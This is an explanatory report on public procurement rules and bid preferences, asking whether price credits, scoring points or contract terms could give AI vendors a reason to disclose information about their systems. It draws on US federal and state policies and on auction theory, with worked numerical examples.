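# Procurement scoring preferences and vendor incentives for AI transparency

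## How do governments compare bids, and where can a preference enter?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments. It accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. In a competitive purchase, the buyer describes what it needs, firms submit bids, and the buyer picks one using rules it published beforehand. Many governments write those rules to favor firms they want to help, usually small firms or domestic producers. A bid preference is any advantage given to a class of bidders when the buyer compares bids.

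A transparency preference would do the same for vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) that disclose specified information about their systems. No government appears to have field-tested such a preference in AI purchasing, so predictions about its effects rest on auction theory, the record of older preferences, and how suppliers have responded to other scored criteria.

### From solicitation to contract

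Officials first work out what they need, then publish a solicitation, which describes the work and the criteria for choosing a winner. Firms decide whether to bid, a decision economists call entry. Preparing a bid costs money whether or not the firm wins. Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, studied California road contracts that the state advertised three to ten weeks before bidding day. In that time a contractor had to buy the detailed plans, negotiate with subcontractors, and list each of them with its task and fee. After the deadline, officials evaluate the bids, sometimes negotiate, and award the contract. In the last stage, performance, the vendor delivers and the buyer checks the work. This stage matters more for AI than for a road because the vendor can alter the product after the award.

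Government buyers must follow the criteria they publish. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Tracker Analysis*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, quotes US statutes that require agencies to choose "considering only cost or price and the other factors included in the solicitation". An agency that wants to favour open vendors therefore has to write that preference into the solicitation, before bids arrive.

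Governments choose winning bids in different ways. The California Department of General Services' *State Contracting Manual* (2024) lists three methods. The contract can go to the lowest responsible bidder ("responsible" roughly means fit to do the work), to the lowest-priced bidder among those that qualify, or to the bidder with the highest score. The third method needs a scoring rule, a published formula that turns price and other criteria into one ranking. A simple rule might give 30 points for price and 70 for quality.

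US federal agencies mostly don't use a formula of that kind. *Source Selection Processes and Techniques*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), allows an agency seeking "best value" to use a tradeoff. The solicitation lists the evaluation factors and their relative importance, and it states whether the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. Officials may then pay more for a better proposal if they judge the benefits worth the extra money and document why. Alternatively, the agency can choose the lowest-priced proposal that is technically acceptable. Officials then check each proposal against a threshold and do not rank the ones that pass, so transparency could enter only as part of the threshold. The same rules tell most agencies to avoid this method, as far as practicable, when they buy information technology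 services.

The US government is rewriting its procurement rules. The procurement lawyer Panichelli (2026), in *Decoding a Revolution*, describes two additions to the methods of award. One lets an agency choose the highest technical rating at any fair and reasonable price, and the other lets it narrow the field of bidders in phases. Panichelli also notes that officials buying commercial products need not score quotations at all. This could substantially limit any preference that works by adding points to a score, since vendors sell much AI software commercially. The government proposed the permanent version of the chapters containing these rules on 18 September 2026, with no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Nearly all agencies already buy under the interim text.

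### Four instruments

A government that wants more disclosure from AI vendors could use any of four instruments, and all of them already exist for other purposes.

A price credit lowers a favoured firm's bid for comparison only. If that firm wins, the government still pays it what it bid. (A favoured firm is simply a bidder that qualifies for the preference.)

Points in a scoring rule have a similar effect where price is one of several criteria. In the looser version used in federal tradeoffs, a factor has a stated importance but no fixed number of points. Some existing factors concern the vendor's conduct more than its product. Under the Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), for instance, officials buying fuel for overseas contingency operations are to consider judging bidders on anticorruption training and compliance.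 A factor for disclosure would be similar to these conduct factors.

A set-aside is stronger because only favoured firms may bid. The federal "Rule of Two" reserves a purchase for small firms when the agency identifies at least two that can supply it. Panichelli notes that statute requires this for purchases between $15,000 and $350,000, and that the rewrite also kept it for larger purchases, except orders under existing multiple-award contracts. A transparency set-aside would shut out every vendor that declined to disclose, however good or cheap its product.

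A minimum requirement also shuts vendors out, but it applies to every bidder and earns no extra points. Edwards and Nash (2026), in *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled*, reproduce a rule for solicitations that promise credit for exceeding the mandatory minimums. Officials may then bargain for performance beyond the minimum, or tell a bidder that its proposal would be more competitive if it dropped the excess and cut its price. A disclosure minimum alone gives a vendor no reason to reveal more than the solicitation demands. Points for further disclosure do give a reason, but they also let a secretive vendor win if its price is low enough or the rest of its bid is good enough.

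Governments can use a preference and a minimum requirement together. California Government Code Section 14838 gives small firms a preference, but they may not use it to meet a minimum requirement.

### The arithmetic of a price credit

Two formulas have the same name. Here, *b* is the lowest bid from a non-favoured firm, *f* is the favoured firm's bid, and *d* is the rate of the credit.

The buyer can reduce the favoured firm's bid, *f*, by a fraction *d* before comparing it with the rival's bid, *b*. The favoured firm wins if *f*(1 − *d*) is below *b*, which means *f* must be below *b*/(1 − *d*). With a 5% discount, that limit is about 1.053 times the rival's bid.

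Under *Computing the Small Business and the Non-Small Business Preferences* in the California Code of Regulations, the state takes 5% of the lowest bid from a firm that is not small and subtracts that amount from the small firm's bid. The small firm therefore wins if its original bid is no more than 5% above that lowest bid.

At 5% the two formulas barely differ, but the gap widens with the rate. With a rival bid of $400,000 and no cap on the credit, the favoured firm can go up to these amounts before it loses:

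| Rate of credit | Discount on the favoured firm's own bid | Credit based on the rival's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $421,053 | $420,000 |
| 10% | $444,444 | $440,000 |
| 25% | $533,333 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $800,000 | $600,000 |

Even careful writers can blur the difference between a percentage of the firm's own bid and a percentage of its rival's. Krasnokutskaya and Seim illustrate a "10 percent bid discount" with a $440,000 bid that counts as $400,000. That fits the formula based on the rival's bid, because $440,000 is 10% more than $400,000. Taking 10% off the firm's own bid would give $396,000. A solicitation that announces a percentage should say which bid the percentage applies to.

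The credit costs the state money only when it changes the winner, and the cost is the gap between the two bids. If the small firm bids $415,000 against $400,000, its bid counts as $395,000, so it wins and the state pays $415,000, which is $15,000 more than the lower bid. If the credit doesn't affect what firms bid, California never pays more than 5% extra. But firms that know about the credit may bid differently, and the programme's measured effects depend heavily on whether they do.

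The preference is also capped at $50,000 per bid, a limit that applies once the lowest non-small bid passes $1 million. In an example from the California State Assembly's 2018 note *How a Bid Preference Works*, a large firm bids $5 million and a small one bids $5.1 million. Five percent would be $250,000, enough for the small firm to win, but the cap cuts the credit to $50,000, so the small firm's bid counts as $5.05 million and it loses. A transparency preference with the same cap would be worth 0.25 percent of a $20 million bid, probably too little to persuade a vendor to open its records.

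Where the award goes to the highest score, the small firm instead receives points equal to 5% of the best score from a firm that is not small. This can be worth much more than 5% of the price. Suppose the best such score is 90 out of 100, so the small firm gets 4.5 extra points. Suppose also that price carries 30 points, with the cheapest bid getting all 30 and every other bid getting 30 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A small firm that matches its rival on quality can then charge nearly 18% more than the rival's lowest price and tie. If price carries 60 points, the figure falls to about 8%, because each point is worth less money when price carries more weight. In a federal tradeoff, nobody can calculate this in advance, because officials decide how to weigh price against everything else when they compare the proposals.

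To get California's small business preference, a firm must be independently owned and operated, must not dominate its field, and must have its principal office and its owners in California, according to the California Department of General Services' *Apply for or Re-Apply for Certification as a Small Business*. Together with its affiliates, it may have at most 100 employees and average annual receipts of $19 million over three tax years. For manufacturers, only the employee limit applies. A separate certification for public works allows 200 employees and $46 million. A state office certifies the firm, and under the California Code of Regulations' *Application of the Small Business and Non-Small Business Preferences*, the firm must at least have applied for certification by the bid deadline.

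A larger firm can earn up to the same credit by committing at least a quarter of its bid price to small subcontractors, though it cannot use the credit to displace a small bidder. In an example from the California Department of General Services' *Non-Small Business Subcontractor Preference and Competitive Solicitations*, such a firm bids $19,870 against a low bid of $19,520. With a $976 credit, its bid counts as $18,894 and ranks ahead of the cheaper one.

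That subcontracting route is probably the closer model for AI transparency. A company can't easily become small to win one contract, so the basic preference for small businesses mostly changes who wins. But a company can choose to hire small subcontractors, just as it can choose to disclose more. A transparency preference is meant to change what vendors do, so it succeeds only if some of them disclose information they would otherwise have withheld.

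### What a vendor could disclose, and to whom

"Transparency" is too vague a word to put in a solicitation. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* covers several different things a buyer might ask about.

Information about training data, the material the developer used to build the model, covers what it contains, where it came from and what is missing. Evaluation results show how the system performed in tests, but a single number can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a fraud-screening tool that flags no claims is still 95% accurate. The buyer needs to know precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags), and the Open Contracting Partnership warns that non-experts confuse precision with accuracy. Known limits are the conditions in which the system fails or treats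 some groups worse than others. Governance covers who answers for failures, who can audit the system, and where a human reviews its output. Information about later changes covers whether the vendor will give notice before it updates or replaces the model, and whether the buyer can go back to the old version.

Developers often put several of these into a model card, a document that summarises a model's training, evaluation results, risks and intended uses. But the firm selling to the government may not have built the model. The company that did, the upstream developer, may hold most of the information, and the seller can pass on only what it receives.

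The items also differ in how far a buyer can check them. A buyer with its own test cases can rerun an evaluation, but it can do much less to check a description of training data it has never seen. A promise to give notice of later changes applies only after the award, so points for it mean little unless the promise is in the contract.

A vendor can disclose information to the buyer in confidence or to the public. Confidential disclosure can be more detailed because rivals don't see it. Edwards and Nash quote the existing federal rule that forbids officials to reveal a bidder's unique technology or intellectual property to a competitor. But confidential disclosure helps only one agency choose one product. Public disclosure also reaches other agencies, researchers and the people whose cases the system will process, and outsiders can catch a false claim that the buyer missed. It is worse for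 the vendor, though, because competitors can read it too, so a preference that rewards both kinds equally will probably produce mostly confidential disclosure. Confidential material may still become public, since the Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to prepare for public records requests, which can release material from a government's files.

Buyers want disclosure because they often cannot judge the product themselves. A road inspector can drill a core sample from the asphalt, but an official comparing two AI systems sees only two demonstrations and two prices, and a weakness may surface only after months of use. If the official can't tell which system is better, they will choose on price, and a vendor that spent money on testing or cleaner data has only raised its own costs. Disclosure could let the official compare some of that hidden quality, provided the information is true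 and the official can understand it. Buyers also need disclosure after the award. The OECD argues that a public body should obtain enough information on how a system works and on its training data, because otherwise it cannot independently maintain or monitor the system it runs.

Whether a preference is a good way to get that information depends on three questions. Does it change what vendors disclose, or does it reward them for what they already publish? Do vendors meet the rule's wording while holding back what the buyer needed to know? And do higher prices or fewer bidders raise costs by more than the information is worth?

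## Do governments already reward transparency when they buy AI?

Governments mostly don't reward transparency when they buy AI. US federal agencies now ask AI vendors for a fair amount of documentation, but they ask every vendor for the same things. Some of it is a minimum requirement, and the rest is documentation the contract requires the winner to provide after the award. A vendor that discloses more than its rivals is therefore no more likely to win, unless officials choose to count the disclosure when they compare bids. Government-wide policy allows them to do that but doesn't require it, and the Energy Department has gone further.

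### What agencies must request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees purchasing policy, set the main federal rule in December 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". The order lets agencies buy a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI that answers prompts in ordinary language) only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials can't judge that without documents, so the memo lists which ones to request. Transparency serves the order's political aim, which determines the facts agencies ask about.

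The memo supplements M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI. Citing M-25-22, OMB adds that agencies should consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when adding new AI features to a model already under contract.

Agencies must request an acceptable use policy in every solicitation for an LLM, to separate appropriate from inappropriate uses. They must also request a model card or a similar card for the system or its data, user resources such as tutorials, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

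This standard is easy to meet. A general inbox satisfies the reporting item, and OMB notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. OMB describes what cards often include but doesn't prescribe their contents, so a developer could pass with either a brief card or a thorough one. Agencies must still obtain enough information to judge compliance, so a demanding official could send the brief card back.

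An agency can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, for instance when the public will use the system. The longer list covers:

- what the developer did in training to make outputs more factual, and whether any training took place abroad
- the system prompt (standing instructions that shape the model's answers) and the kinds of output that filters block
- red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave
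- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as putting matched pairs of political prompts to the model
- changes made by a vendor that did not build the model, such as extra filters or further training

An official comparing two products would learn far more from these items than from a tutorial and an inbox. But if an agency decides it needs them, it asks every bidder for them, so they too are a minimum requirement.

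OMB also limits the requests. Where practicable, agencies should avoid compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who holds them run a copy. Agencies should also take into account that resellers may have less information to share. A preference based on the number of documents provided would therefore tend to favour developers selling their own models, even over a reseller willing to disclose everything it had.

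OMB wants agencies to label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". A requirement is material, roughly, if a breach matters enough for the government to reject the vendor or stop paying it. The label helps an agency terminate the contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem, and may also increase the legal risk of making a false statement.

In footnote 12, OMB allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. Agencies could use this to give preference to transparency, but each one decides whether to have such a factor, how much it counts and what earns a good rating.

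Vendors' incentive to disclose depends on whether officials rate the disclosure itself or the results it reports. Suppose one vendor submits a bias test with mediocre results and its rival submits only the required card. If officials rate the results, the vendor that submitted the test may score lower than its rival. If they rate how complete and well supported the disclosure is, that vendor gains. Both approaches fit the footnote, but only rating the disclosure itself is a transparency preference in the strict sense. Rating the results is an ordinary judgement of quality based on disclosed evidence.

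Under the memo, agencies need not apply the requirements to LLMs they acquire under a free, open-source licence, though they should do their own checks before use. The exemption depends on the licence, so agencies don't have to ask for a card even when a free model has none.

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Its memo expires in December 2027 unless extended, so developers have little reason to build a documentation team for this rule alone.

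### How the Energy Department applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter of 8 May to the department's contracting officers about purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

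Contracting officers should include eight items in solicitations and contract requirements. Most are demands on the vendor, such as minimum accuracy, a plan for bias testing, "model documentation and transparency disclosures", and a description of where the data came from. But the last is "evaluation criteria addressing responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". The department's definition of responsible AI includes transparency, so an official could score a vendor higher for disclosing more.

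That is the closest these federal rules come to a scored transparency preference, but it falls short of one. Transparency is one of several qualities in the definition, alongside fairness and robustness. The department sets no weight for the criterion and doesn't address whether fuller disclosure should earn a better rating, so a vendor couldn't tell from the letter how much one more test report would help its bid. The letter tells buyers what to do, but only the solicitations and award records since May could establish whether officials scored transparency and whether it changed who won.

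The clause attached to the letter is much more specific and sets out contract duties. The contractor must document, at no extra charge, the system's capabilities, limits and known risks, and its data characteristics "where reasonably knowable". It must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its outputs. On request, it must describe its red teaming and the system prompts that materially affect behaviour. It must also recheck compliance every year, unless the government sets another schedule. Several of these duties come from OMB's longer list, which the memo leaves to each agency's judgement, and the Energy Department has written them into its standard clause.

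If the contractor fails to fix a breach in time, the department may, as one remedy, record it in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, which federal buyers often consider when choosing among bidders. A vendor that withheld required documents on one contract could then be at a disadvantage when bidding on the next. This gives vendors a competitive reason to keep their promises, but not to promise more than the clause requires.

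### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government order from, so its terms can reach far more vendors than one department's letter. In 2026 it published two drafts of clause 552.239-7001, and the final version took effect on 19 October.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the March draft of its AI contract clause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the June draft. The FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the final text.

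| | March draft | June draft | In effect since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems generally | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the LLM is incidental | LLMs that process government data and are a material feature of the purchase, including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Contractor must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms, with relief for fully open models and open components |
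| Notice of harmful changes | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Government's own testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left for the contracting officer to set | 25% of the affected order |

GSA asked for the most information in March. Contractors would have had to list every AI system they used on the contract within 30 days of the award. They would also have had to provide, on request and in confidence, existing documentation on the system's decision-making logic, known biases, limitations and performance, plus "any other information necessary" for monitoring. In June, GSA added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI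 Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) interprets this as a direct response to industry concerns.

The final clause drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". But Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request.

The seven-day notice requirement remained in both rewrites. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes outputs less truthful or the system less capable. This covers changes made after the award, which a disclosure in a bid cannot cover. In the drafts, though, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tests its updates may have nothing to report.

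The government's right to test partly makes up for that. Under the March draft, officials could run their own automated benchmarks on the live system at any time, and the contractor had to provide the tools for doing so. They could also keep the test questions secret, which prevents a vendor from tuning its model to them. Letson and colleagues found that this right to secrecy carried over into June. The final clause keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses. An agency could use such tests to check a vendor's disclosures, but the contract terms apply only after it has chosen the vendor.

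Companies objected that the duties would fall on firms that couldn't carry them out. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models through its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control. GSA wanted intermediate steps disclosed, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors in this position can't compel that disclosure.

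The companies' point about control is a good one, although they have an obvious interest in lighter terms. GSA has since softened the clause, so that contractors need only use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* also lists subcontractors' attestations among the ways a contractor demonstrates compliance, along with passing the terms down and documenting its checks. So some of what the government learns about the supply chain may be a subcontractor's statement about itself, relayed by the contractor.

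### Why the relief for fully open models resembles a preference

The final clause rewards one form of transparency through a flow-down, a requirement that the prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) copy certain terms into its agreements with subcontractors. A supplier that can't accept those terms may drop out of the bid.

The June draft applied flow-down terms to companies by role, and developer was one of the roles. Nvidia argued that a company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could not meet these terms, so the rule would exclude such models from government contracts. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

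GSA responded with new definitions. An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and datasets all available for public inspection, including the data for training, validation and testing. Open components are pieces of an LLM available as free and open-source software. Prime contractors need not pass down the terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control for fully open models or open components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

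So a developer that publishes its data and code gets easier terms than one that publishes only its weights. These terms reduce the cost of bidding but don't add points to the developer's score.

Suppose that checking and negotiating the foreign-control terms costs a contractor $20,000 on a $400,000 order. A contractor using a fully open model avoids that cost and can bid $380,000, or 5% less, for the same profit. Unlike a price credit, this might lower what the government pays, but the government gives up some assurance about who controls the model.

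The relief has several weaknesses as an incentive to disclose. Nobody set its size, which depends on what the terms would have cost each vendor. A US-owned developer with no foreign ties might save almost nothing by publishing its data, while one with a complicated ownership structure might save a lot. The relief is also all or nothing, so a company that releases its weights and a detailed account of its training data, but not the data itself, gets the same treatment as one that releases only the weights. Publishing the data could help rivals or invite copyright claims, and an exemption from some contract terms seems unlikely to outweigh those risks for a large commercial developer.

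Another change in the final clause probably shrinks the benefit further. GSA now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or otherwise handles government data. Nvidia had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely adopted that approach. A company that posts its weights online and never handles government data would seem to fall outside the definition, whether or not it publishes its training data. If so, the special treatment for fully open models matters mainly when the developer also hosts the model or helps to run it.

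The relief does at least depend on public disclosure, unlike requirements that a contractor can meet by handing over documents in confidence. But most of the benefit will probably go to developers that already publish everything for other reasons and so don't need the incentive.

### California's missing certifications

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes" (State of California, 2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, vendors would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and civil liberties.

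California's announced plan would set a minimum requirement based on self-attestation, a vendor's own statement that it meets a criterion. Vendors would have to explain their safeguards, which is more informative than ticking a box, but a vendor could describe its policy on bias in detail without disclosing any test results. California's officials know how to operate a price credit, but the plan would not give AI vendors one for disclosing more.

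The recommendations were due on 28 July. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September, mentions the March order but not what became of the certifications, and the state does not appear to have published the outcome elsewhere. Ropes & Gray stressed that the March order created no binding duties for AI companies and left Newsom to decide whether and how to use the recommendations. In September Newsom turned to independent verification, setting 2027 deadlines for carrying out a new state law on organisations that check AI models.

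### Canada and the European Union

Canada and the EU have also relied on contract terms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that automate decisions about people to keep a right to access and test proprietary systems. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI purchasing are voluntary terms that a public buyer can add to a contract, and they include duties to supply technical documentation and instructions for use. Both could give a buyer more information than a model card does, but the supplier must provide it under the contract and earns no points for doing so.

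However, buyers write award criteria separately for each tender, so a city or ministry could have given points for AI transparency even without a national rule about it.

### Rubenstein's case for evaluation factors

The idea of making vendors compete on these qualities predates the current rules. In *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), the law professor David Rubenstein proposed building ethical concerns such as transparency into federal purchasing, including the criteria agencies use to choose vendors. Vendors would then have a commercial reason to address those concerns before the government signed a contract.

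Footnote 12 already permits much of this for LLMs. An agency could keep OMB's short list as the minimum and use the longer list as an evaluation factor. A vendor that supplied its bias tests, with methods an official could follow, would then get a better rating than one that supplied only a card. The agency would not need a new statute or list of documents.

It would need officials willing to do extra work, though. Reading test reports takes time and expertise, and a losing bidder may challenge a rating that officials can't explain. To reward disclosure, an agency that buys commercial products without scoring quotations would first have to choose a more elaborate way of comparing vendors than the rules require.

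## How does a preference change what firms bid and who competes?

If agencies gave credit for disclosure, firms would know about it before they bid, and many would bid differently. Even a buyer that cares only about price can benefit from favouring the weaker group of firms, meaning the group whose costs tend to be higher. The buyer sometimes has to turn down the lowest bid, but it can pay less on average because firms in the stronger group have to bid lower to win.

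The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 which auction rules give the best expected price when bidders know things the organiser doesn't. *Government procurement and international trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989) applies his theorem to governments buying from domestic and foreign firms. It treats the favoured trait as fixed, which is more realistic for nationality than for disclosure. Still, a transparency preference would affect prices in the same ways even if no vendor changed what it disclosed.

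### Why a buyer may favour the weaker group

The buyer holds an auction because it doesn't know what the job would cost each firm. At best, it knows roughly how costs vary within each group. A strong firm facing weak rivals can bid well above its own cost and still win. A credit for the weak firms reduces that margin, but it also means the buyer sometimes awards the contract to a weak firm at a higher price.

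McAfee and McMillan's condition for the best balance uses this quantity:

*Jᵢ*(*c*) = *c* + *Gᵢ*(*c*) / *gᵢ*(*c*)

Here *i* is the group (domestic or foreign) and *c* is a firm's cost of doing the job. *Gᵢ*(*c*) is the probability that a firm from group *i* has a cost of *c* or less. The density *gᵢ*(*c*) is the rate at which that probability rises with *c*, so it is high where many firms have costs close to *c*. To minimise its expected payment, the buyer should choose the firm with the lowest *J*, which may not have the lowest cost.

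The second term is easier to understand with a single supplier. Suppose the buyer offers a firm a price *p*, and the firm accepts if its cost is lower, which happens with probability *G*(*p*). Adding a dollar to the offer raises that probability by *g*(*p*), but the buyer also pays the extra dollar whenever the firm would have accepted the old offer. The buyer therefore spends *p* plus *G*(*p*)/*g*(*p*) for each unit of added probability. It pays the fraction because it doesn't know the firm's cost, and in McAfee and McMillan's model the fraction equals the winner's expected profit.

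Suppose strong firms' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 to 200, and weak firms' costs anywhere from 120 to 220. *G*/*g* is then the firm's cost minus the lowest possible cost in its group. A strong firm with a cost of 150 has a *J* of 150 + 50 = 200. A weak firm with a cost of 155 has a *J* of 155 + 35 = 190, so the buyer should choose it even though its cost is higher. The buyer should choose the weak firm over this strong firm as long as the weak firm's cost is below 160. That difference of 10 is half the difference between the two groups' lowest possible costs.

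The weaker group should get the preference when the two groups' costs differ only in their average and *G*/*g* rises with cost. More generally, domestic firms should get it if the ratio of the foreign *G* to the domestic *G* falls as cost rises. Equal treatment is best only if that ratio is constant, which is unlikely.

The model assumes that each firm knows its own cost, that only a few firms bid, and that the winner can't pass the whole job to a losing rival. The last assumption seems doubtful for AI, since a favoured reseller might win and then supply a rival's model. The condition also covers only price. A government willing to pay $3 more for a favoured firm can subtract $3 from that firm's *J*. For a transparency preference, the amount subtracted would reflect the value of the information.

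### One contract, three firms

An open descending auction, in which firms keep undercutting each other until only one is left, makes the effects easy to see. Suppose firm A qualifies for a 5% credit and firms B and C do not. B's cost is 100 and C's is 110. Each firm will go as low as its cost but no lower. The credit follows the California convention, so A wins if its bid is no more than 5% above the lowest bid from B or C. (Ignore ties and the last cent.)

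| Case | Without the credit | With the credit | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost is 95 | A wins at 100 | A wins at 105 | +5 |
| A's cost is 104 | B wins at 104 | A wins at 105 | +1 |
| A's cost is 108 | B wins at 108 | B wins at 102.86 | −5.14 |
| A's cost is 104 and the credit keeps B away | B wins at 104 | A wins at up to 115.50 | up to +11.50 |

When A's cost is 104, B stops bidding at 100 and A can win with 105, so the government selects the costlier firm. It pays only 1 more than it would without the preference, but the job uses 104 worth of resources instead of 100. B bears most of the loss, because it would otherwise have made a profit of 4.

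When A's cost is 108, A loses with or without the credit. But the credit forces B to bid 102.86 rather than just under 108, because A's 108 is 5% above 102.86. This pressure on rivals saves the government 5.14 without changing the winner. Measuring the credit's effect by counting the contracts that went to a higher bidder would miss this saving. McAfee and McMillan criticised studies of domestic preferences for ignoring how firms change their bids.

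If A's cost is 95, it would have won without the credit, which only lets it charge 5 more. A transparency preference could likewise let a vendor charge more when it already publishes everything and already has the best price.

Whether the credit saves money overall depends on how often each case comes up. If A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 110, a 5% credit lowers the average price by about 1.3, provided B and C still bid. A credit of about 3.3% would save the most, and anything above roughly 6.7% would cost more than having no credit. At 10%, A always wins and the government pays 110, compared with an average of 105 without the credit. If A's cost instead lies between 95 and 105, which makes A as strong as B on average, the 5% credit raises the average price by 3.75.

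Governments usually take sealed bids, so A has to guess B's final price instead of watching it fall. The same incentives apply, but less exactly. *Investigating bid preferences at low-price, sealed-bid auctions with endogenous participation* (Hubbard and Paarsch, 2009) notes that favoured firms may inflate their bids and still win, while other firms may bid more aggressively.

### How large a preference saves money

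McAfee and McMillan simulated auctions in which foreign firms' costs were spread evenly from 100 to 200 and domestic firms' costs were higher by a fixed percentage. With two firms in each group, the government could expect to pay these amounts:

| Domestic firms' cost disadvantage | Best preference | Price with no preference | Price with the best preference | Price with a 10% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
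| 10% | 3.8% | 146.52 | 146.25 | 147.00 |
| 25% | 8.8% | 154.46 | 153.24 | 153.26 |
| 50% | 16.6% | 162.82 | 160.38 | 160.82 |

As a rule of thumb, the best preference is about a third of the cost gap. *Procuring Innovation Through Bid Preference* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule assumes costs are evenly spread.

The savings are small. Even with a 50% cost gap, the best preference cuts the price by only 1.5%, and with a 10% gap it saves less than 0.2%. At that 10% gap, the government would pay slightly more with a 10% preference than with none. More competition shrinks the effect further. With fifteen firms in each group, varying the preference between zero and 25% changed the price by at most 0.07%.

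A mistaken preference can raise prices by much more than a well-chosen one lowers them. In a simulation with two domestic firms and five foreign ones, a government that gave the domestic firms a 25% preference when they were already 10% cheaper would pay 9.6% more than with no preference. Excluding the stronger group is even worse. With two firms in each group and a 10% cost gap in favor of the foreign firms, the expected price is 147 under a 10% preference but 183 if only the domestic firms may bid. This is a strong argument against a transparency set-aside in a market with few vendors.

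The buyer needs to know which group of vendors has higher costs, and by roughly how much. It is often fair to guess that small firms do. *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets* (Mummalaneni, 2026) estimated that preferred vendors in Virginia generally had higher costs, and that larger discounts there could have saved money. The guess is much harder for AI vendors that disclose more. Testing and documentation might raise their costs above those of other vendors, but a large developer can spread that expense over many customers and may have lower costs to begin with. I'd be wary of any promise that a transparency preference will pay for itself.

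*Using Quotas to Enhance Competition in Asymmetric Auctions* (Hellerstein, Higgins and Roberts, 2014) studies a way to avoid this problem when a buyer awards several contracts at once. The buyer limits how many contracts any one group of firms can win, without having to know which group is stronger. The limit makes firms in the stronger group compete harder with each other. A buyer purchasing a single AI system can't use such a quota.

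### The limit on the premium, and what happens when B stays away

A price credit does come with a built-in limit. With *b* for the lowest non-favoured bid, *f* for the favoured firm's bid and *d* for the rate of the credit, the favoured firm wins under the California convention only if:

*f* − *db* ≤ *b*, so *f* ≤ (1 + *d*)*b*, and therefore (*f* − *b*)/*b* ≤ *d*

With a 5% credit, a favoured winner can't charge more than 5% above the best rival bid. In the three-firm auction, the total price increase can't exceed 5% either, as long as B and C both bid, because the price is at least B's cost of 100 without the credit and at most 105 with it.

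But the limit applies to the best rival bid actually submitted. If the credit deters B from bidding, the best rival is C, which stops at 110, and A can win with any bid up to 115.50. That is 5% above C's bid, as the rule allows, but 11% above the 104 the government would have paid without the credit. Losing B accounts for 6 of the extra 11.50, because B's absence would have raised the price to 110 even with no credit. The credit on top of C's higher bid adds the other 5.50. No percentage in the solicitation limits the price increase from lost entry.

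B might well decide not to bid. In Krasnokutskaya and Seim's model, a firm compares the cost of preparing a bid with the profit it can expect, and it learns what the job would cost only after paying for the preparation. In a simpler version, suppose B thinks A's cost is equally likely to be 104 or 108. Without the credit, B would make a profit of 4 or 8 before preparation costs, an average of 6. With the credit, it would make nothing or 2.86, an average of 1.43. If a bid costs 3 to prepare, B can expect to profit from bidding without the credit but to lose money with it.

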